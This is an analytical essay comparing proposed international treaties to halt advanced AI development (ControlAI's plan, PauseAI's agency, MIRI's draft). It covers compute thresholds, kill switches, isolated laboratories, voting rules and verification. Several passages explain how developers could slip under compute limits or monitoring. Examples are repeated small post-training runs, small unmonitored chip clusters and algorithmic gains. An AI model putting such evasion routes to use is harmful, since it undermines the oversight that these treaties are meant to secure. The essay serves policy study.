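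If the licence came through, the company would start training, and the regulator would have little time to notice if it failed to stop where it had promised. At rated speed, a thousand H100 chips would cover the remaining distance from 9 × 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP in

10^23 ÷ (1,000 × 9.9 × 10^14) ≈ 10^5 seconds,

or about 28 hours. Ten thousand chips would take less than three hours. Real chips are slower than their rating, which buys some time, though probably not enough for an official in one country to telephone an official in another. An emergency system that worked on this scale would have to be largely automatic, or the regulator would have to stop companies well short of the limit.

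A finished model could still break the rules without exceeding any limit on computing power. Miotti proposes that governments test AI against remote workers on the same paid tasks. A model that outperformed them would be treated as having crossed a compute threshold, however little computing power it had used. This is meant to catch better algorithms, but a company might pay to develop a model and only then learn that it belongs in the class reserved for GUARD.

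The company might then argue before a tribunal that the test was badly designed, while a rival government might argue that the regulator should never have granted the licence. A reader of *A Narrow Path* raised a related problem with the kill switch, which is that a cloud company or developer holding it may hesitate to use it because shutting down is costly. The reader suggested that the regulator should hold the switch, and that companies should be able to sue for damages if the regulator used it unnecessarily. The regulator could then act freely in an emergency and still be held accountable for mistakes afterwards.

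The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, hears disputes only between states that have accepted its authority. If the AI tribunal worked the same way, the company would have to persuade its government to bring the case. The International Court also usually takes years to reach a judgment, although it can order temporary measures within weeks. It would be safest to keep the AI model switched off until the judges decided, but then a long case would cost the company most of the model's commercial value even if it won.

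Judges would need experts to explain whether the test was sound. The people who knew most about models above the limit would work for GUARD, since nobody else could legally build them. The commission would probably depend on them too, so formally separate bodies could end up relying on one small set of experts.

The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a proposal from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, divides the work further. It suggests a council for political decisions, a commission for scientific advice, an agency to set standards and monitor compliance, a joint laboratory, and a way to settle disputes. Separating advice from inspection might give the judges a second opinion, but it would not increase the number of people who have worked on the most powerful systems.

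### The objection to an exempt laboratory

If nobody knows how to control a system much more capable than the present ones, a treaty that forbids companies to train above the limit but builds an international laboratory to do so seems to move the danger into the laboratory. One reader of *A Narrow Path* described GUARD, the proposed laboratory, as a variant of the proposals for a Manhattan Project for AI, with more attention to long-term stability and a ban on competitors.

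Some of Miotti's remarks strengthen the objection. He said the makers of the first atomic bomb worried that it might ignite the atmosphere, but could at least calculate the risk because they had a theory of nuclear physics. AI has no such theory, he said, and humanity will not get repeated attempts. GUARD's scientists would also lack one. ControlAI hopes to develop a science of intelligence in Phase 2, but Miotti places the laboratory in Phase 1.

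The main reply is that people behave differently without a race. A company that stops to investigate something odd loses ground to its competitors, and safer designs often perform worse, so the market favours unsafe ones. MAGIC would have no competitors, so its staff could stop for as long as they liked. ITER, the experimental fusion reactor that 35 nations are building together in France, suggests that such patience is possible. Its members signed their agreement in 2006, and the reactor has yet to run. That delay is discouraging for fusion power, but a similar pace could be acceptable for a laboratory instructed to go slowly.

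Hausenloy and colleagues also rely on different methods. Today's models are "black boxes", meaning that nobody can tell from their parameters what they will do, and MAGIC would look for designs with limits that people can understand in advance. One example is "cognitive emulation", an attempt to build predictable systems that copy human reasoning, which was then the research programme of Miotti's employer, Conjecture. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that there is little evidence yet for such designs and that the designs cannot compete with black boxes that have more computing power. Part of their argument that such designs are possible is that humans are human-level systems that do not wipe out humanity on their own.

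The remaining safeguards are isolation and a requirement for evidence. *Taking control* would let MAGIC build more powerful systems only once its researchers and world leaders had compelling evidence that they could do so safely. Miotti also intends GUARD to stop short of superintelligence. He wants it to build "transformative" AI, which could automate much of the world's work while staying under human control. He would find the line where AI becomes dangerous and stay below it by a safety margin, as engineers do with bridges, though he says that people have a very hard time drawing that line today.

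Isolating a laboratory makes it harder to gather evidence about its models. Hausenloy and colleagues quote the head of Anthropic as saying that a company has to release a model to a million people before it discovers some of the things the model can do. They use the remark to show how poorly developers understand their products, but an isolated laboratory could not release its models and so might understand them even less well. Mathematical proof would avoid this problem, and Miotti points out that engineers have formally verified some software for military helicopters. However, people wrote that software line by line to a specification, and nobody has a comparable specification for a general AI. Miotti suggests starting with proofs about a few core components under stated assumptions, which is more realistic but guarantees much less.

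The laboratory could also weaken the limit on computing power that protects everyone else. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that if its scientists found a way to get the same ability from a smaller model, anyone who applied the method to the largest existing models would get much stronger ones. A company could do this without exceeding the legal limit. Hausenloy and colleagues would therefore vet the research before sharing it, even with scientists from member states. This is reasonable, but it means the treaty's success would depend on keeping such methods secret for decades.

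The objection seems right that training powerful systems is risky, but too strong as an argument against any joint laboratory. Much of MAGIC's early work, such as studying models at the level of GPT-4, would be no more dangerous than what companies were already doing. The danger begins when the staff move to more capable models, and the important question then is who gives permission. The *Framework Convention* has a useful rule for this. It would confine very risky AI to the joint laboratory and prohibit the development of AI that poses an extreme risk to humanity until sufficient safety measures exist. MIRI's draft is even more cautious, with no joint laboratory during the halt.

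### Who would control the institutions

The podcast's host also raised with Miotti the concern that international bodies with power over what everyone on Earth may build would amount to a kind of authoritarianism. Miotti answered that people are also forbidden to build nuclear weapons in their back gardens, and few call that totalitarian. He added that the more widely dangerous AI spreads, the more surveillance governments will need to contain it, so early limits would protect privacy better than late ones. This is a fair defence of having rules, but it does not address the possibility that a government, or the staff, might take over the body that applies them. That risk is greater for GUARD than for an inspectorate, because GUARD would possess the most powerful AI in the world.

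Control of these institutions would depend largely on their voting rules. If each member had one vote, as at CERN, a majority of small states could overrule the United States and China, which would have to give up the most. The MIRI draft avoids this by giving each of the two a veto. A commission or laboratory with the same rule would be safer from capture by a majority, but it would stop working whenever Washington and Beijing disagreed. The rule might need to differ by decision. Vetoing the training of a more powerful model is safe because the laboratory carries on as before, but a veto over inspections would let a suspected country refuse one.

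A reader of *A Narrow Path* suggested that GUARD should sell shares and subscriptions to its models, as AI companies do, to make the plan more attractive to the industry and speed up the work. Contributions from member states would be slower and more political. But a laboratory that depended on sales would have a reason to release models sooner and make them more capable, which is the commercial pressure the plan is meant to remove. Shareholders would also want influence over its decisions.

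The host country could also be a problem. A small neutral state is unlikely to seize the laboratory, but it might not be able to stop a large one from doing so. *AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence*, a later proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, tries to prevent a takeover by dividing power. An international organisation would control computing resources, but every participating nation would also have substantial means of its own to detect and halt dangerous AI development anywhere in the world. A government that captured the organisation would therefore still face the others. However, many governments would be able to shut down AI projects in other countries, and some would be tempted to do so for reasons unrelated to safety.

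## Who would govern under the PauseAI and MIRI plans

PauseAI would put AI under an agency that answers to as many countries as possible, while MIRI's draft would leave the main decisions to the United States and China. Both plans include a technical agency and differ mainly over who can overrule it.

### PauseAI's agency

PauseAI models its proposed agency on the IAEA, but the agency would approve AI projects directly, whereas the IAEA leaves reactor licensing to national regulators. A developer would need permission before training a model above a certain size and again before releasing it. Permission to release would depend on tests for dangerous capabilities, including red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. The agency would also hold regular meetings on progress in safety research.

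PauseAI suggests one billion parameters as the size above which a training run needs approval. That is very small. By a common rule of thumb, a developer trains a model on about 20 tokens (fragments of words) for each parameter, and each token costs about six operations per parameter. A billion-parameter model would therefore take

6 × 10^9 × (20 × 10^9) ≈ 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP,

which a single H100 could perform at its rated speed in a day and a half. The MIRI draft requires no approval for runs up to 80 times larger. With PauseAI's number, the agency would have to process applications from students, which would leave it less time for the companies that matter. PauseAI gives the figure only as an example, so negotiators could easily raise it.

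It is less clear who would run the agency, and PauseAI has changed its position on who must join. By February 2025 it had dropped its demand that all 193 UN members sign. It asked instead for a new treaty-making process that would be fast, involve both the United States and China, win "buy-in from all countries", and not be subject to a veto by any single country. The most recent version on record dates from April 2026, at least two revisions after the one that required every member's signature.

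Dropping the requirement that every UN member sign was sensible, because it would have given every government a veto. The Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer took 22 years to reach every UN member, and Egypt and North Korea are among those that still have not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. The requirement would also have left out Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips but is not a UN member.

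The new demands conflict because international law generally binds a state only to what it has accepted, so a process that no country can veto cannot guarantee that every country takes part. The main exception is the UN Security Council, which can impose duties on all UN members. In 2004 it ordered every state to pass laws to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. But the United States and China both have vetoes there, and PauseAI does not explain how its process would avoid them.

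The 2026 version of PauseAI's plan calls the body the International AI Safety Agency and extends the coalition veto to the instructions and values that makers give a superhuman system. It requires a "sufficiently large coalition" but doesn't specify the size. If the threshold were a third of UN members, 65 states could block a deployment, and the 54 African members would need 11 allies. Poor countries could then bargain over who benefits from such a system. A coalition that used the veto unwisely would delay the benefits of AI, but it could not make anyone build something dangerous.

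### The two-member council

Article III of the MIRI draft creates an Executive Council and a Coalition Technical Body. The Council sets policy, adopts the budget and appoints the Director-General, who heads the technical body for a four-year term and can serve a second. The United States and China are the Council's only members at first, and they alone pay the regular budget. The Council can act only by consensus, including on inspections of suspected sites, and any member can veto the technical body's decisions. The two countries may invite other states to join their discussions and see sensitive information, but not to vote.

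The technical body does the daily work through seven divisions, which include chip tracking, research controls and legal compliance. It also proposes changes to definitions and technical rules. Scher and colleagues want the body to be able to decide quickly, so if waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the limits on training, the size of chip cluster that parties must declare, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

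All this depends on the two governments agreeing on a Director-General, and the draft does not provide for an acting one. The World Trade Organization also chooses its head by consensus. It had no head for six months from the end of August 2020, partly because the United States opposed the candidate most other members supported. Its deputies kept the office running, but the MIRI draft gives the emergency power only to the Director-General.

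Article XIV gives the Council even more control by letting it amend the agreement, including the rules on its own membership. The Council must send a proposed amendment to all parties with an explanation, but it does not need their consent. Other parties may suggest amendments, which the Council must consider but need not adopt. They may also attend the review conference held every three years, but Article XIV does not give the conference power to change the agreement.

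The MIRI draft would let the United States and China amend the agreement for all its members, which is unusual for a treaty. Under the NPT, an amendment binds only the states that ratify it. The IAEA's statute is closer to the MIRI draft, since an amendment accepted by two-thirds of the members binds the rest, though they may leave if they object. Suppose Brazil joined on the understanding that its companies could keep using existing models, and the Council later amended the agreement to restrict those too. Brazil would have to comply without a vote in its Congress, or give twelve months' notice to withdraw and surrender its larger chip clusters. American senators might also object to a treaty that their president and China could rewrite without them.

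### From fifteen members to two

MIRI's governance team also wrote the earlier draft on the website of If Anyone Builds It. That draft creates an International Superintelligence Agency modeled on the structure of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which administers the Chemical Weapons Convention. The new agency's Conference, where every party has one vote, sets policy and elects most of the Council. A Technical Secretariat carries out the agency's work.

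| | Website draft | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Council | 5 permanent members of the UN Security Council and 10 elected members | United States and China; others by amendment |
| Ordinary decisions | Majority | Consensus |
| Emergency change to a limit | 30 days, then a majority vote | 30 days, then consensus |
| Amendment | Needs every party's acceptance | Needs the Council's consensus |
| Who pays | All parties | Council members |

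The largest change is that neither the United States nor China has a veto in the website's Council. A quorum is ten members, so six votes could carry a decision. The two countries are the most important parties, yet they could lose a vote by thirteen to two.

Scher and colleagues explain that the Council in the MIRI draft should reflect who has power over AI, and that an agreement is easiest to adapt when few states must approve changes. They also wanted the United States and China to give up as little autonomy as possible. The earlier draft made the agency the main verifier. In the later one, each country uses its own intelligence services to check compliance, and the technical body shares everything it learns with both. Abecassis, one of Scher's co-authors, compares the agreement to the defensive coalitions that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat. The comparison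 fits the verification arrangement, because allies usually keep their own armies.

The notes to the If Anyone Builds It draft had already raised the main difficulty, which is that a central agency requires more trust, and governments might doubt that it could act independently of its most powerful members. The notes mentioned an alternative, a deal between the United States and China that other states could join later. The draft uses the larger body because it assumes a world in which many governments have already recognised the danger. To address the fear that the strongest members would dominate, MIRI's later draft gives them formal control. That might reassure Washington and Beijing, but it does nothing to reassure other governments. Scher and colleagues leave open whether more states should join the Council, and MIRI's summary says it may "perhaps ultimately" consist of just the first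 two.

### When the training limit becomes too high

The MIRI draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP partly because its authors expect smaller runs to be safe with the algorithms of mid-2025. But the computing work needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of about three a year. Suppose that, after the agreement takes effect, somebody finds another improvement as large as the transformer's, a factor of 7.2. A legal run of 10^24 FLOP could then produce a model that would previously have needed 7.2 × 10^24. That is more than twice what went into DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025. To restore the original margin, the limit would have to fall to

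10^24 ÷ 7.2 ≈ 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

Under Article XIII, the technical body can test models that developers train with its permission, partly to detect when a given amount of computing starts to produce more capable models. Its officials run the tests at its own facilities or at monitored data centres, and other states do not get access to the models. The tests should reveal an improved training method that is in open use, but would probably miss one that a laboratory kept secret.

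Once the staff were convinced, the Director-General could lower the limit the same day for every party, but both Council members would have to approve the change within thirty days. If Washington approved it and Beijing did not, the limit would go back up to 10^24. Beijing might think the tests exaggerated the danger, or worry that American companies could keep running better models from before the agreement, so that a lower limit on new training would preserve their lead.

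China might be able to veto an emergency change before its thirty days are up. One clause keeps the change in force for that long, but another lets any Council member veto the technical body's decisions, with no exception for emergencies. The draft also does not say whether the Director-General could reissue the order when it expires. If that is allowed, China might be unable to stop it by dismissing the Director-General, since a recall seems to need American agreement too. Negotiators would need to settle these points before an emergency.

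A deadlock would do less harm in the case of large declared runs, because the draft also restricts them in ways that don't require a joint decision. Above 10^22 FLOP, developers may use only techniques on the technical body's whitelist, so the new algorithm would be forbidden until the body added it. American and Chinese inspectors must also approve each of these runs in writing before it starts, so Washington could refuse any run it considered too powerful, even while the official limit remained at 10^24.

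Neither barrier applies below 10^22 FLOP, where developers need no approval, or to undeclared sets of chips too small to count as a covered cluster. Scher and colleagues note that smaller clusters will need monitoring as algorithms improve. A 7.2-fold improvement would lower the size that needs monitoring from 16 H100-equivalents to about two. The Director-General could order that change, but it would have little effect within thirty days, because the draft gives parties 120 days to find and declare clusters of more than 16, and smaller ones are harder to find. Only a lasting change would help, and that would need the Council's agreement.

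In the same case, the Council in the website's draft would instead seek consensus for 24 hours and then vote, so China could not block the lower limit alone. However, the agency would then have to get China to obey a rule it had voted against. PauseAI's agency must approve every sizeable run, so it could more simply refuse those that used the new method, without changing any limit.

### Every country or two

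Large treaty bodies can be slow even when the case for acting is strong. In March 2018 someone used a Novichok nerve agent to poison a former Russian spy in England. The members of the Chemical Weapons Convention took until November 2019 to add the Novichok family to their list of the most tightly controlled chemicals, and the change took effect the following June. At the historical rate of progress, a limit on AI training would become six times weaker in the 20 months between the poisoning and that decision. The decision was slow partly because all the members had to make it, and the smaller boards of such organisations can move faster. In June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions and with China and Russia voting against. The website's draft gives urgent questions to a council of fifteen, which would probably be quick enough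 but would have a harder time ruling against China itself.

Scher and colleagues cite the missile treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union as a precedent for separate national verification, and Scher made the same comparison in his 2025 talk. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is an encouraging example, because the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles within three years of its entry into force. But the treaty had no neutral judge. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden missile, and after the two had argued for five years, the United States withdrew. The treaty also limited only the weapons of the countries that ran it, so it is better evidence that two rivals can check each other than that they can make rules for everybody else.

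The NPT is a closer model for that. The United States and the Soviet Union proposed identical drafts in 1967, and other governments then bargained for promises of nuclear disarmament and access to peaceful nuclear technology. India still refused to join, largely because it thought the treaty permanently divided states into those with privileges and those without. The MIRI draft would create a similar division and give the excluded states fewer ways to object. The Netherlands and South Korea, which supply machines and memory that AI chips need, would have to put their industries under rules they had no vote on.

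Taiwan's position would be even worse. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could declare itself bound by the agreement, as it does with the NPT, and accept inspections. Taiwan already lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear facilities under an arrangement that also includes the United States. China does not control the IAEA, but under the MIRI draft it would have a veto over the body monitoring Taiwan's chip factories and would receive all the information that body collected. Taiwan could reasonably see this as a threat to its security, so the agreement would probably need a special arrangement that Beijing might refuse.

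A council of two is also easier to capture if the two cooperate. If both governments decided that their own companies deserved exemptions, no other party could stop them, and they could even amend Article I and build superintelligence together. Scher and colleagues argue that the consensus rule protects the agreement against pressure to relax its limits, but it does so only while at least one of the two governments supports those limits. In the website's draft, by contrast, exemptions from the training rules need two-thirds of the Council, and one party can block an amendment.

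Larger bodies can be captured by recruiting new members for their votes. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted 25 to 7 for a moratorium on commercial whaling, after conservation groups had encouraged sympathetic countries to join. Critics later accused Japan of using aid to bring in members who would vote the other way. An AI treaty that gave every country a vote would attract the same tactics and much more money. The whaling moratorium has still lasted, mainly because ending it takes a three-quarters majority. This suggests the rule for loosening a ban matters more than the number of members.

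The consensus rule in the MIRI draft makes the limits as hard to tighten as to loosen, which matters if algorithms keep improving. If they improved at the historical rate despite the limits on research, then after one year of deadlock a training run at the 10^24 FLOP limit would be as effective as a run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP had been, which is what DeepSeek-V3 took. After three years the figure would be 2.7 × 10^25. Adding members would give more states a say but make deadlock more likely. If each member independently had an 80% chance of supporting a proposal, two members would both agree 64% of the time, five would all agree 33% of the time, and fifteen only 4% of the time. A majority of fifteen would approve it more than 99% of the time. These percentages are only illustrative, because governments do not decide independently.

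One solution would be to let any Council member keep an emergency limit in force, while still requiring everyone's agreement to relax the original limits. The MIRI draft similarly lets either country's inspectors refuse a training run. The Council could then admit the Netherlands or South Korea without giving them the power to block a necessary tightening. However, a country with strong existing models might tighten the limits to keep its rivals from catching up. To reduce this risk, negotiators could cap how far one member can lower a limit, or require the technical body to confirm that algorithms have improved.

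## Limits on the computing power used to train AI

Nobody can measure how close an AI system is to superintelligence, so the campaign groups propose limits on the computing used to train it. The limits range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, and exceeding one could lead to anything from an audit to an outright ban. Much of the work of any body governing the halt would be applying these limits.

### The limits and their legal effect

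Miotti's 2023 draft has two limits. States would prohibit anyone, civilian or military, from developing, transferring, possessing or using an AI system above the Moratorium Threshold, which starts at 10^24 FLOP. Developers and users of systems between the Danger Threshold of 10^21 FLOP and the Moratorium Threshold would have to show that they had adequate safeguards, such as information security, outside audits and predictions of dangerous abilities. The draft also bans human-level AI and superintelligence, regardless of the computing power used to train them.

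The MIRI draft sets the same ceiling for new training runs but is much more lenient because it does not ban possession of existing models above that ceiling. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Miotti's text would make it illegal to run or even keep any of them, and because developers have published the weights of many, states would have to search private computers for copies. Scher and colleagues consider that infeasible, so they would leave the old models in use but cap post-training on them at 10^23 FLOP. New runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval, and smaller ones would not.

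The three tests in PauseAI's October 2024 version set the line at 10^12 parameters, 10^25 FLOP or performance expected to exceed GPT-4's, and they fit together badly. Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates the computing work behind AI models, puts GPT-4 itself at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so a model could be over the limit without being as powerful as GPT-4. Parameters are also a poor guide to computing work. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them on each token. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter and token, its training on 15.5 trillion tokens took

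6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.55 × 10^13) ≈ 3 × 10^24 FLOP,

so it sits at PauseAI's parameter limit with less than a third of the permitted computing work.

In the brief for its Direct Institutional Plan, ControlAI asks governments to license every data centre faster than 10^17 FLOP/s, which is about a hundred H100s. An unlicensed data centre just below that limit, running at its rated speed, could perform 10^24 FLOP in about 116 days, enough to train a model that the MIRI draft bans. ControlAI also wants regulators to license AI developers whose models pass certain compute thresholds or scores on tests of general intelligence, but this would cover such a training run only if the threshold were low enough.

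| Plan | Limit | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 | 10^21 FLOP (Danger Threshold) | Developers and users must show safeguards |
| | 10^24 FLOP (Moratorium Threshold) | Ban on development, possession and use |
| PauseAI, October 2024 | About 10^9 parameters | Agency must approve the run |
| | 10^12 parameters, 10^25 FLOP, or expected to beat GPT-4 | No training without guaranteed safety |
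| ControlAI, Direct Institutional Plan | Data centre of 10^17 FLOP/s | Licence |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | 10^22 FLOP | Report, approval and monitoring |
| | 10^23 FLOP of post-training | Ban |
| | 10^24 FLOP | Ban |

Existing laws use such thresholds to decide which developers must meet extra requirements. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model and report serious incidents. California's 2025 law on frontier AI has a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The MIRI draft would set its ban on training at 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold.

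Both treaty drafts include ways to lift or exceed the ceiling. Under Miotti's text, the future agency could lift the Moratorium Threshold if it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely. In the MIRI draft, the technical body can exempt individual projects from the ceiling.

### Counting the operations

Computers can do arithmetic with more or fewer digits per number. The usual formats use 32, 16 or 8 bits, and shorter numbers are faster to process. An H100, for example, performs 990 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and about twice as many with 8-bit ones. Developers have therefore moved much of their training to the shorter formats.

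Miotti's draft defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation and gives no rate for converting between formats. On a literal reading, a run that used only 8-bit arithmetic would contain no FLOPs. The MIRI draft avoids this by counting every run both as the number of operations performed and as the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, then using the higher figure. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers therefore doesn't lower a developer's count, because the number of operations performed still applies.

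The MIRI draft counts computing that adjusts a model's parameters as part of a training run, including fine-tuning and large searches for the best training settings. On a plain reading, it does not count the computing used to run an old model to write training material for a new one. This can take substantial computing, and good material can greatly improve the new model.

Article IV of the MIRI draft also applies its limits to each run separately, without adding up successive runs on the same model. A developer could post-train an old model a hundred times, using just under 10^22 FLOP each time, without reporting anything. The total would be nearly ten times the ceiling on post-training. Negotiators could fix this by counting all the training a model has received since the agreement began, but every developer would then have to keep a training record that inspectors could trust.

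### Getting a run approved

Suppose a company in Seoul wants to use 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train a model that drafts and translates contracts. This is thirty times the level at which approval becomes necessary, but below the level at which training is banned. Before the run starts, South Korea would have to send the technical body a report with all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. The body's staff could examine the material at the company's site, under supervision, with a log of what they opened and precautions against copying. If the company withheld anything, the body could refuse the run for that reason alone.

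Developers often adjust a training run partway through, so the technical body would approve a set of small changes in advance and the company would report each one it made. American and Chinese inspectors would then visit the training facility to check that the code used only techniques on an approved list. According to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, the list would probably contain methods that existed before the agreement took effect. Each inspector could demand changes or withhold the written approval the run needs, but could not remove data or storage devices.

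Once training began, the technical body could ask for checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, and for the finished model. If the checkpoints showed worrying abilities, it could order a pause for as long as it thought necessary.

The company would be showing its code and data to officials from the two countries where its strongest competitors are based. Scher and colleagues anticipate this and say the logs and access rules should protect sensitive information, including trade secrets, health records and bank data. These precautions might stop an inspector from copying files, but the inspector could still remember useful ideas. Article IV also sets no deadline for the inspectors and does not require them to give reasons for a refusal, so an American inspector could block the Korean model to protect American software companies.

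American companies would need Chinese approval for training runs and Chinese companies would need American approval, so either government could expect retaliation if it refused runs without good reason. South Korea has no inspector, so it could not retaliate in this way. The draft partly addresses this by letting the technical body declare a presumption of approval for classes of work it considers safe, which could include contract software.

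### Why the line is at sixteen chips

These procedures only help if developers report their runs. To catch those who do not, the MIRI draft requires states to declare and monitor every set of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues justify the number partly by how long a smaller, unmonitored set would need to reach the training limits. They assume 8-bit arithmetic and chips that achieve half their rated speed, which they call realistic but optimistic. Sixteen H100s would then perform

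16 × (1.98 × 10^15) × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

Someone who spent $500,000 on chips in 2025 could reach the approval line of 10^22 FLOP in about 7.3 days. Scher and colleagues accept this because models of that size have so far seemed harmless. Reaching 10^24 FLOP would take a hundred times as long, or two years. Doing that in secret is much less practical. MIRI says the run would be longer than any before it and that somebody might detect it.

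This two-year margin applies only to training new models. The ceiling on post-training is ten times lower, so the same sixteen chips would reach it in 73 days. In a year, their owner could do five times the permitted amount of post-training on a powerful model whose weights are already public. An improved version of an existing frontier model seems at least as worrying as a new model trained with 10^24 FLOP, so the draft is weaker here than the two-year margin implies.

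A lower threshold would help, but it would be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think finding a data centre with 10,000 chips is probably fairly easy, while finding fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult. They suggest that negotiators might still need to lower the threshold to eight chips. MIRI concedes that even the present threshold "probably isn't reliably monitorable".

At the other extreme, a site with 100,000 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP in under three hours at its rated speed. Daily inspections would come too late, so the draft calls for continuous monitoring of what declared chips are doing.

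### How the limits compare with existing models

Training most well-known AI models of 2025 took more computing power than the MIRI draft would allow. Scher and colleagues use estimates of about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3, 4 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-R1, which was built on it, and 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120B, an openly released OpenAI model. The largest estimate that Epoch AI had published by September 2025 was about 5 × 10^26, or 500 times the ceiling, for xAI's Grok 4. Companies seldom publish these figures, and the biggest runs since then have probably been larger. According to MIRI, a run at the ceiling would cost only about a million dollars.

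Scher and colleagues deliberately set the ceiling below the frontier, citing arms treaties that did something similar. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, and START I made the United States and the Soviet Union phase out more than four thousand warheads each. But those treaties eliminated existing weapons, while the MIRI draft leaves the strongest models running and prevents anyone from building equally strong ones. Companies would therefore have good reason to finish their biggest runs before it took effect. International law bars a state that has signed a treaty from defeating its purpose before it takes effect, though governments could argue about whether one more training run does that. Negotiators could avoid the argument by applying a temporary cap from the day of signature.

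The limit on post-training would also matter in practice. DeepSeek post-trained V3 to make R1, which reasons at length before answering. The estimates of computing power used to train the two models differ by about 10^24 FLOP. Because the estimates are rounded, the post-training could have used much less than that, but it probably still used several times the 10^23 FLOP that the draft allows. For a model the size of Grok 4, that allowance would be 0.02% of the computing power used in the original training.

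### How better algorithms weaken a fixed limit

Miotti and MIRI chose the same limit of 10^24 FLOP two years apart, but MIRI's is looser because training became more efficient in between. Scher and colleagues use an estimate from Anson Ho and others that efficiency triples each year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP in late 2025 could achieve what had taken 9 × 10^24 in late 2023, so MIRI's limit would have had to be about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP to be as strict as Miotti's.

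The rate may be much higher. In December 2025, MIRI's governance team estimated that "catch-up" progress, the yearly reduction in the computing needed to match an earlier model, is a factor of 16 to 60. This table shows, for each rate, how much computing it would take at the original efficiency to match a run of 10^24 FLOP.

| Time since the limit was set | 3 times a year | 16 times a year | 60 times a year |
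|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^25 |
| 2 years | 9 × 10^24 | 2.6 × 10^26 | 3.6 × 10^27 |

At the slowest rate, a legal training run would match a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the size of Grok 4's, after nearly six years. At 16 times a year it would take a little over two years, and at 60 times about eighteen months. The sixteen-chip limit would fail along with the training limit, because after two years at 16 times a year, sixteen H100s could do the equivalent of an original 10^24 FLOP run in three days.

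Ho and his colleagues measured how well models predict text on standard benchmarks, while estimates of catch-up progress measure what finished models can do. The catch-up estimates therefore include gains from better training data and post-training, which barely show up in text-prediction scores. They also include gains from training small models on the answers of larger ones, a shortcut open only to developers who are catching up. Some of the apparent gain may not be real, because developers can tune small models to the tests used to compare them.

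Which rate matters depends on the purpose of the limit. A government that wants to stop anyone from matching today's best models should use the catch-up rate, and a fixed limit of 10^24 FLOP would then fail quickly. Fast catch-up is less worrying if the aim is to prevent superintelligence, because a developer who trains a model on a stronger model's answers has nothing left to copy after matching it. Copies of models that remain in legal use also add little danger, although they may lack the safeguards that companies built around the originals. MIRI is mainly concerned with superintelligence, and it keeps the limit below the frontier because it does not know how far beyond the frontier the danger begins.

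Even the slow rate would make a fixed limit ineffective during a long halt, because algorithms that became three times as efficient each year would be about 3.5 billion times as efficient after twenty years. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* argues that better software could raise "effective compute", the amount of computing adjusted for how well algorithms use it, about a trillionfold, which would take about 25 years at the slow rate. If that is even roughly right, algorithms would not stop improving soon enough to keep the limit effective. PauseAI expects that someone will eventually be able to train a potentially superintelligent model for a few thousand dollars, perhaps on consumer hardware. At the slow rate, training a model as capable as one that costs a million dollars now would cost about $4,000 in five years, even if chips did not improve.

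The MIRI draft tries to slow this erosion by restricting research on algorithms. If the restrictions worked perfectly, the limit would weaken only until they took effect. MIRI assumed in late 2025 that this would take one to two years, and most of the first year has now passed. Over two years the limit would weaken ninefold at the slow rate and 3,600-fold at the fastest, so the parties would need to set a new number on the day they signed instead of copying the one in the draft.

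If the research restrictions worked only partly, the limit would have to keep falling. Miotti's draft provides for a review in Geneva at least once a year. At the slow rate, each annual meeting would have to cut the limit by two-thirds, a large cut but one that diplomats could agree on in advance. At 60 times a year, the limit would have to fall by almost 30% every month, too fast for an annual conference. An automatic schedule would be safer. If the limit fell by a fixed proportion each year unless the technical body found that algorithms had stopped improving, a deadlock between governments would leave the rule stricter instead of looser. The drawback is that if the research restrictions succeeded, the limit might end up much lower than necessary.

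### Whether computing power is the right thing to limit

Some critics object to compute thresholds altogether. Sara Hooker, who then ran the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued in a 2024 essay that the relationship between computing power and risk is very uncertain and changes quickly, and that thresholds as governments had designed them would probably fail to reduce risk. She also thinks people overestimate how well they can predict which skills will appear at which scale.

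A limit on training compute can ban a weaker model and allow a stronger one. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon 180B in 2023 after training its 180 billion parameters on 3.5 trillion tokens, which took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The next year, Meta released Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens using about 7 × 10^23 FLOP. People who compared answers from unnamed models on the website Chatbot Arena rated Llama's well above Falcon's. The MIRI draft would have banned Falcon and let inspectors approve Llama.

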